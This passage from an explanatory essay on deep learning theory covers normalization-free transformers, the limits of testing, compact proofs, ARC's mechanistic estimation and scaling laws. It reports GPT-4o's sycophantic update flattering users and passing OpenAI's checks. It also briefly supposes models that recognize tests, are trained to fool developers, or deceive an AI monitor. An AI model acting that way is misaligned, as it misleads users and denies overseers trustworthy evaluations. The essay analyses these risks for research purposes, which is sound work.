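Transformers use a related technique, layer normalization, which computes its averages over the numbers that represent a single token rather than across a batch. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open language models released since 2023 use a simpler form that doesn't subtract the mean, because that step added computation and contributed little.

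Zhu, Chen, LeCun and two colleagues (2025) went further in *Transformers without Normalization*. They plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained networks and found that the points often formed an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flattened at the extremes. They then replaced each normalization layer with a function of that shape, tanh(α*x*), where training adjusts α. The function transforms each number separately and computes no averages.

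| Model | Measure | With normalization | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an image transformer | Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-50, an older image network | Accuracy | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| VGG19, an older image network | Accuracy | 72.7% | 71.0% |

When they kept α but removed the tanh, training diverged, so the flattening apparently matters. The replacement did worse in the two older networks, which use Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization. The results show that transformers can do without layer normalization, but not that batch normalization was unnecessary in the networks it was designed for. The language models also needed careful tuning of α's starting value, which had to be smaller in wider networks.

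Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better function. They first tested which properties mattered, then searched a large set of candidates that had those properties. The best one, which they named Derf, reached 82.8% accuracy on the same image task. One property they tested was whether the function's outputs balance around zero. They expected this to help partly because it might reduce internal covariate shift, and it did help. Moving the function up or down by 1 lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, and moving it by 2 made training fail. Researchers were still getting useful experiments from the discredited theory, much as people once had from alchemy.

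Later work found conditions under which these replacements fail. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter language model with layer normalization and with tanh in its place. With 1 million tokens of training text, the tanh version had a 27.3% lower loss on new text because it memorized less. With 118 million tokens, its loss was 18.8% higher. Even the larger run used fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Zhu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on nearly thirty, so the two sets of results don't conflict directly.

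The optimizer also matters. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026), the Muon optimizer made weights grow so fast that 83% of the inputs to Derf in one layer landed on the flat part of its curve, where very different inputs give the same output. With AdamW, the figure was 10%. A developer who knows why Derf fails there can watch for the problem or compress the inputs first. In the same experiments, compressing the inputs removed the flattening and recovered about half the lost performance. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) adds a theoretical analysis of how signals pass through such networks before training starts, and tests its predictions on image models. Derf models were more sensitive than normalized ones to depth and to the choice of starting weights.

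### What the wrong explanation cost

The mistake did little harm to people who used batch normalization, because their networks trained faster whether or not they accepted internal covariate shift as the reason. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the technique's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

Any harm the wrong explanation did was to the search for alternatives. Someone who believed it would have had little reason to try a normalization method that made layer inputs less stable, though several such methods work about as well. Zhu and colleagues point out that designers of new architectures often replaced attention or convolution but almost always kept normalization. In their measurements, replacing it cut the time for a training pass of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by 8.2%. That would be a large saving on an expensive run, but it's hard to attribute the missed saving to the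 wrong explanation, because developers had good experimental reasons to keep normalization, and earlier attempts to remove it had often given worse results.

Zhu and colleagues got the idea for the replacement from plotting what normalization layers do in trained networks, not from the better explanation. Anyone could have made those plots years earlier. This supports Rahimi's request for simple experiments more than it supports a demand for theory.

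### Does the steam engine show that theory will follow?

*Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (Lawrence, 2016) compares large internet companies, which have so much data that they can profit from inefficient methods, to the coalfields where Thomas Newcomen's steam engine spread. Newcomen built the engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It was too inefficient to be practical in the tin mines near his home, but in the coalfields fuel was easy to get. The comparison could also apply to companies with enough computing power to test hundreds of guesses.

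James Watt, LeCun's example of an engineer who came before the theory, improved the steam engine by finding out what was wrong with it. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, he measured how much steam it used and realized that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled at every stroke. He added a separate chamber for condensing the steam so that the cylinder could stay hot. Watt worked without thermodynamics but not by blind trial and error, and his approach was roughly what Rahimi was asking for.

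Theory later gave engineers something that Watt's measurements could not. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In the form that later physicists gave it,

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 21% of that heat into work. At 300°C the limit rises to 49%. Engineers could now tell how much room for improvement was left, and that higher temperatures would raise the limit while a different working fluid would not. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although he had to depart from it to make the engine run.

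This is a good reason to want a theory of neural networks, but not much evidence that one will arrive. LeCun's list contains only technologies that eventually got a theory. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully agree on how they work. Theory can also come first. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before anyone produced them, although radio did come before information theory, as LeCun says.

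In a later reply to Rahimi, which Synced quotes, LeCun said that neural networks might never have simple theorems, for the same reasons that nobody has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. Astronomers instead calculate the orbits one small step at a time. Deep learning researchers can also apply the rule that updates a network's parameters step by step, but doing so is the same as training the network.

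## What would a precise theory offer that experiments do not?

A theory can answer some questions without a step-by-step calculation. No general formula gives the motion of turbulent water in a pipe, for example, but engineers can easily predict whether the flow will be turbulent. Simon and colleagues compare this to what theorists can do for neural networks. The prediction depends on the fluid's density ρ, speed *v* and viscosity μ, and on the pipe's diameter *D*:

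Reynolds number = ρ*vD*/μ

Water moving at 5 centimeters a second through a pipe 2 centimeters wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and flows smoothly. At 50 centimeters a second, the number is about 10,000 and the flow is turbulent. Engineers learned from experiments that the change usually comes between about 2,000 and 4,000. But because speed, pipe width, density and viscosity affect the flow only through this number, engineers don't have to test each one separately, and a result from a narrow pipe also holds for a wide one with the same Reynolds number.

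Simon and colleagues set seven aims for learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training. It should be:

- *fundamental*, so that it starts from the rules of training and eventually explains any assumptions it makes along the way
- *mathematical*, with unambiguous statements about quantities
- *predictive*, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check
- *comprehensive*, covering training, internal representations and final parameters in one account
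- *intuitive*, giving simple insight in preference to technical complexity
- *useful*, reducing the tuning of hyperparameters, helping developers design datasets and giving safety research a firm basis
- *humble*, with clear limits on where it applies

A comprehensive theory could easily become too complicated to be intuitive, so proponents of a precise theory accept that it will leave out detail. They also expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the large ones.

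A theory like this would mostly produce average-case predictions of training, such as the loss that networks of a certain size typically reach. Scaling laws already predict this loss, though without deriving it. A company about to release a model wants to know what that particular model will do. It could estimate this from the model's parameters, calculating, for example, that the model will reveal a password in about one conversation in ten million. The estimate might be wrong, whereas a guarantee can't be wrong if its assumptions hold, but a guarantee can be too weak to be useful, such as one that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every network.

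### What a clean test record shows

Developers already estimate a model's behavior by testing it. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the team needs about three million tests without a failure. Rates this low matter for popular products. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would appear 500 times a week.

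Running three million tests may be feasible if a program can check short answers, but not if a person has to read every answer or if each test is a software project that takes the model a day.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. The team learns little about other questions from three million rewordings of one question, and users constantly make requests that no tester imagined. A model might also recognize that it is being tested. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, points out that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for a trap set to reveal bad behavior. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

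### The GPT-4o update

Tests also measure only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's checks.

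The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately can miss this kind of interaction.

Before release, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behavior. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the staff who chatted with it said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk and discouraged sycophancy in its written guidelines. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company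 began restoring the old version.

The sycophancy was common, so a modest test for it would probably have been enough to find it. OpenAI decided to add such tests afterward. The sycophancy may even have improved the results of the user trial, since people often like answers that agree with them.

A theory that could predict how several rewards combine would have helped, because staff would have known to look for sycophancy. Nobody has such a theory for a model like GPT-4o. A method for calculating how often the model flatters people would not have been enough, because someone would still have had to define flattery and think to measure it, as with a test.

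### Proving how accurate a network is

The surest way to avoid relying on a sample is to check every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a task small enough for this. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, which gives 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92% of inputs.

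Running a network on every possible list of four numbers proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of lists by 64. This approach is far from feasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for every increase of 1 and hardly depends on the number's position in the list. The network then copies the numbers into its answer in proportion to their weights. In the list 7, 41, 40, 12, the 41 gets about 77% of the weight, the 40 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none.

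Since the head takes a weighted average, its result for a mixed list lies between its results for simpler ones. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a network must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list contains only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one of the others. To cover 7, 41, 40, 12, they could check lists made from 41, 12 and 7, and lists made from 41, 12 and 40. For each combination they assumed the least favorable order. This cut the work by a factor of about four million, but the proof now guaranteed only 95.3% accuracy, because it counts some lists as failures that the network gets right.

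A still shorter proof uses the finding that a number's weight depends on its size and only slightly on the last number in the list. It groups the numbers well below the largest and treats them all as if they were as harmful as the worst of them.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
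| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, with cruder arithmetic | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. The cruder arithmetic finds the worst values of two related quantities separately, even if those values can't occur together, and this alone halves the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple description more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out part of the mechanism will produce a weak guarantee or a long proof.

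The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the part of the computation that nobody can explain. A simple description of a table of weights leaves small errors, and unless there is a known reason why they cancel, the proof has to cover the worst combination. One hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100. In a deep network, such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer.

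The problem appeared even in these one-layer networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified three tables of weights separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case.

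### Estimating behavior from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, wants to use a network's parameters to estimate how often it will behave in a given way, without running it on a sample of inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see one. A tester who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in all.

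The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true risk would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than estimated. The center responds that such a coincidence must have a structural cause, which a good explanation of the network would include. Nobody has proved this hypothesis for neural networks in general.

The center has turned the idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any architecture, some method can use a network's parameters and an explanation of its structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as long as the list of parameters and just as unreadable, since only a program needs to use it.

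The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a word the center has not formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. An ordinary tester would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic method that began with an expected average of 0 would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, unless an explanation also covered the rest. This seems far too cautious for most software, but it makes more sense for a model whose training has rewarded it for looking good on the inputs that people check.

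The center's best results so far concern networks with random, untrained parameters. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated the average output of such networks over random inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.)

A precise theory can give an exact value where an experiment would give an estimate. Suppose a unit replaces negative values with zero, and its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. An estimate made by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

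For a whole network, Wu and colleagues start with a bell curve for the inputs and calculate the averages and correlations of each layer's outputs from those of the layer before. The outputs don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks corrections for skew and for more complicated departures from it. Tracking more corrections makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. For a network with *n* units per layer and a typical error of ε, the running times grow as follows:

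sampling: time ∝ *n*²/ε²
calculation: time ∝ *n*/ε²

Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers, and only when the error has to be small. The proof also requires the function in each unit to be a polynomial, but their experiments used the common function that replaces negative values with zero. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It often took longer to run, though, because the team had not seriously tried to optimize the program for its hardware.

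The advantage was greater for rare outputs. A tester who runs *N* samples learns almost nothing about an event much rarer than one in *N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the calculation sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in *N*. *Low probability estimation* summarizes the center's earlier work on rare outputs, in which methods that used a model's internals also beat simple sampling. The team then moved to random networks because they are simpler.

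In 2026 the center and AIcrowd held a public contest on the same kind of problem. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide. Contestants could use enough computation to run such a network about 65,000 times.

The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. With random parameters, each layer's outputs stay close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough to describe them. Training can make one complicated relationship among many units important, and the method would miss it without information identifying it. The center hopes to supply that information as part of the explanation, updated at each step of training.

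### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center has spent the most time on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that its staff describe in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, as input. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁. The values of *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the two numbers fall in. In four of the regions, the network is right regardless of their exact values. In the other two, a perfect result would require *a*₀ and *a*₁ to be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this the staff calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which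 is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The staff also apply a stricter test, which adds up how surprising the facts behind an explanation are. For this network the total was about 40 bits, as surprising as guessing 40 coin tosses correctly. They think training had to do roughly that much selection to find the network, so the explanation leaves little unexplained. A longer list of special cases could predict the error rate equally well but fail this test.

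| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from parameters | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling | 99% |

In the largest of the three networks, the staff worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the staff could not work out their roles. The hand-built version uses the same general idea but has 22 hidden units, and the staff have not managed to match most of them to units in the trained network. Knowing a good way to do the task was therefore not enough to calculate how often this network fails.

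The center says that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a "major research breakthrough." In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult for models of this size. A large language model can do all of these tasks, so a full account of such a model would have to explain how it finds the second-largest number in a list.

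These failures are weaker evidence against a theory of averages. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and their formulas work better when there are more molecules. Simon and colleagues similarly expect their theory to work best for large networks. But even a completely successful theory of averages might not show whether a particular model has a rare and dangerous fault.

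### Capability, reliability and the remaining gaps

Average-case predictions would mainly help developers make models more capable. Simon and colleagues hope for faster training, less tuning, and better performance from the same data and computation. Guarantees and estimates from a model's parameters would mainly make models more reliable, by showing how often they fail and under what conditions.

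If a dangerous event is so rare that it never occurs during ordinary training, that training can't teach the model to avoid it. If a precise theory let developers estimate the event's probability from the model's parameters, they could train the model to reduce that estimate. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version of this, training one network to imitate another without using any samples. It worked, but did no better than ordinary training.

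An accurate theory could still fail to predict the properties people care about. Simon and colleagues describe a physics, a biology and a psychology of networks, with psychology covering a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They place their own theory furthest from psychology and expect interpretability research to connect the two. Until it does, someone could predict the loss of a future model like GPT-4o to three decimal places without knowing that it would flatter people.

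The methods that work best for making estimates from a model's parameters assume that inputs come from a known mathematical distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of what people will ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview from the Alignment Research Center, suggests learning about the inputs from samples while still analyzing the model from its parameters. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, a risk that doesn't arise with users' questions. The center has done little concrete work on this so far.

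Someone also has to specify which outputs are bad. In the center's proposal, another AI system would check for catastrophic outputs, but a more capable model might deceive it. Even an accurate estimate of how often the checker flags an output would then badly understate the danger.

The structure of a trained network may also be very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a model's parameters were scrambled in this way, an analyst who had only the finished model could learn no more by studying the parameters than by testing the model. The center therefore plans to watch training and record new structure as it forms. According to the same overview, the center doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to describe structure and use it in an estimate.

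## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained?

Developers routinely forecast a model's average loss before training it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. This is much easier than calculating from a large model's parameters how often it will misbehave, which nobody can do yet.

### How to divide the computation

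Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established the method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by training transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, in which each doubling of a quantity such as model size cuts loss by the same proportion. With plenty of data, loss fell in proportion to 1/*N*^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. Within broad limits, making the network deeper and narrower or shallower and wider had little effect on loss.

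The curves also led to advice about how to divide computation between model size and text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer who makes the model larger has to train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

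Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were far too large for their data. They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher had. Chinchilla scored more than 67% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

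Kaplan's curves fit the experiments well, but the advice based on them was wrong. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out those in the word-embedding tables, which make up a large share of a small model but a small share of a large one. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) found other causes, including optimizer settings that didn't suit every model size. When small models are badly tuned, a smooth curve through their results can still mispredict how larger models will perform.

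### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their experiments in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss of the trained model. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss due to limited data. *A* and *B* set the scale of these terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly they shrink. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

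For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. For Gopher, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Gopher's greater size lowers its loss by 0.03, but training on less text raises it by almost 0.09.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from the positions and colors of the points in a published graph. The formula fitted those points poorly. The margins of error were also implausibly small, because they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Refitting the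 formula to the reconstructed data gave *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658.

| | Published constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss for Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Best model for Chinchilla's computation | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter in that model | 93 | 18 |

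The refit barely changed the predicted losses, but it more than doubled the size of the recommended model. The loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so a small error in the fitted curve can move the optimum a long way. With the published constants, shrinking Chinchilla from 70 billion to 32 billion parameters and using the saved compute to train on more text would lower the loss by only 0.007. The refit agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann's team had used, and with the model they built.

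The correction also reduced the estimated room for improvement. The gap between Chinchilla's loss and the lowest loss that any amount of scale could reach fell from 0.25 with the published constants to 0.16 with the refitted ones.

Neither version of the formula accounts for the compute needed to run a model after training. A small model needs less, so developers often train one on far more text than the formula recommends. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

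### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for a much larger model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff fitted a curve to models that they had trained by the same methods with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. The curve had a simpler form:

loss = *c* + *k*/*C*^*m*

where *C* is the computation used in training and the fit supplies *c*, *k* and *m*. Staff made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any of its early results, and the final loss was very close to it. They measured the loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

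This is strong evidence that a loss curve fitted to small models can predict the loss of a much larger one, but OpenAI had first developed training methods that behaved predictably at different sizes. If a learning rate suits the small models but not the large one, the large model's loss will differ from the prediction. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and the amount of computation used to train it secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

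The company also forecast one ability, GPT-4's success at solving short programming problems from a set called HumanEval. Staff based the forecast on models trained with at least 1,000 times less computation. They left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate in each group. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

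### Loss is easier to predict than ability

The logarithm matters because abilities can appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Someone who counted only solved problems would see little progress and then a jump.

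In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular progress is, using 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* by Gadre and colleagues (2024). On 18 tasks, or 39%, performance followed a straight line once they applied a simple mathematical transformation to the loss. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, changed direction, got worse as loss improved, varied too much to show a clear line, or showed no trend.

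Comparisons between training datasets were also fragile, because developers need to measure every model's loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Training on RedPajama looked better than training on C4 for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured loss on computer code.

Some of the irregularities came from how researchers set up the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another study, which offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models had similar losses, but a trend appeared in Gadre's experiments, which covered a wider range of losses. The 39% therefore measures how often prediction worked under the research practice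 of the time. Lourie and colleagues think better measurement may raise it.

Gadre and colleagues predicted models' average error well over a group of tasks on which small models already beat chance, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute of the models they were predicting. Irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average, so a company can't rely on the average to know whether its next model will be able to carry out one particular task, such as finding a flaw in a computer system.

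### Reinforcement learning

Loss on ordinary text is also a poor guide to reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a predictable curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They tracked how often a model solved math problems that they had held out of training. A success rate cannot pass 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve with a ceiling instead of a power law:

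score = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*k*)

*R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *R*max is the ceiling, and *C* is the computation so far. *C*mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 40%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours, with *k* = 1. It will score 50% at that point, 56% after 8,000 GPU-hours and 58.8% after 32,000.

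The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely toward a ceiling of about 61%. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours, and it matched the results up to 45,000. These predictions are useful, but a developer would have to complete half of the longest run to predict the rest. The predictions extend to only two or three times the compute used for fitting, compared with at least 1,000 times for GPT-4.

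The curves were more useful for comparing methods. Some changes raised the ceiling, and others mostly affected how fast the model approached it. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of examples slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compared scores early would have chosen the wrong batch size.

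A model can remain far below its ceiling even after a lot of training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. The company found that capabilities kept improving with more computation and saw "no sign of a plateau". This is consistent with Khatri's S-shape, because a model well below the curve's midpoint shows no plateau either, but it makes the ceiling hard to estimate.

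Predicting what a new training method will do is harder than predicting how a run already under way will continue. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) fitted one formula to thirteen reinforcement learning recipes, using models with up to 85 million parameters in an artificial world. When the researchers left one recipe out of the fit, and its settings lay between those of the others, the formula predicted its result. The formula failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, and the researchers concluded that it described the settings they had run but did not predict new ones.

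Other researchers have extrapolated the parameters themselves. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million entries, but the simplest kind of change multiplies one list of 4,096 numbers by another, so 8,192 numbers describe it. Keeping only the largest change of this kind in each table recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. They found this pattern in 13 models and with 10 training algorithms. They then estimated the final change from a short early part of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The method works even though the pattern doesn't explain why one direction of change matters so much.

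### Why the exponents are still measurements

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, which scientists also found by measurement. Astronomers could use Kepler's laws to calculate a planet's position decades before Newton derived those laws from gravity. Newton's theory also showed that Kepler's laws fail where the planets' pull on one another becomes significant. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting where a scaling curve will bend.

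All five constants in Hoffmann's formula come from fitting, and they depend on the data, the training method and the form of the equation. Kaplan's exponent for data was 0.095, in a formula with no *E* term. Two fits to the same set of Hoffmann's runs gave exponents of 0.28 and about 0.37. A developer who changes the training text has to measure the constants again.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reviews many explanations for why loss follows a power law. One is geometric. If the data vary in *d* independent ways, halving the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbor takes about 2^*d* times as many training examples. Loss therefore falls as a power law in the number of examples, and it falls more slowly when *d* is larger.

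Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If it needs the *k*th skill with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*s*), the combined frequency for all skills after the first *n* is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*s*. A model that learns skills in this order will improve along a power law, even if it learns each one suddenly. This would also fit the sudden gains on individual tasks.

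A third explanation concerns the model more than the data. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and the interference between them may shrink as a power law of the network's width. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments in which power laws appeared even though the artificial data contained none. Because many mechanisms can produce the general shape, a smooth curve is weak evidence for any of them, and calculating the exponent in advance is a much harder test.

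### Calculating an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues did this for models limited by their data, with enough parameters and computation that neither held them back. Their theory starts from the fact that nearby words are more strongly related than distant ones. They measured the correlation between tokens *n* positions apart and found that it fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^β. A training set of *P* tokens also contains chance correlations, with a typical size proportional to 1/√*P*. The model can learn from a real correlation only if it stands out from these, which sets a longest usable distance, *n**:

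1/(*n**)^β ∝ 1/√*P*, so *n** ∝ *P*^(1/(2β))

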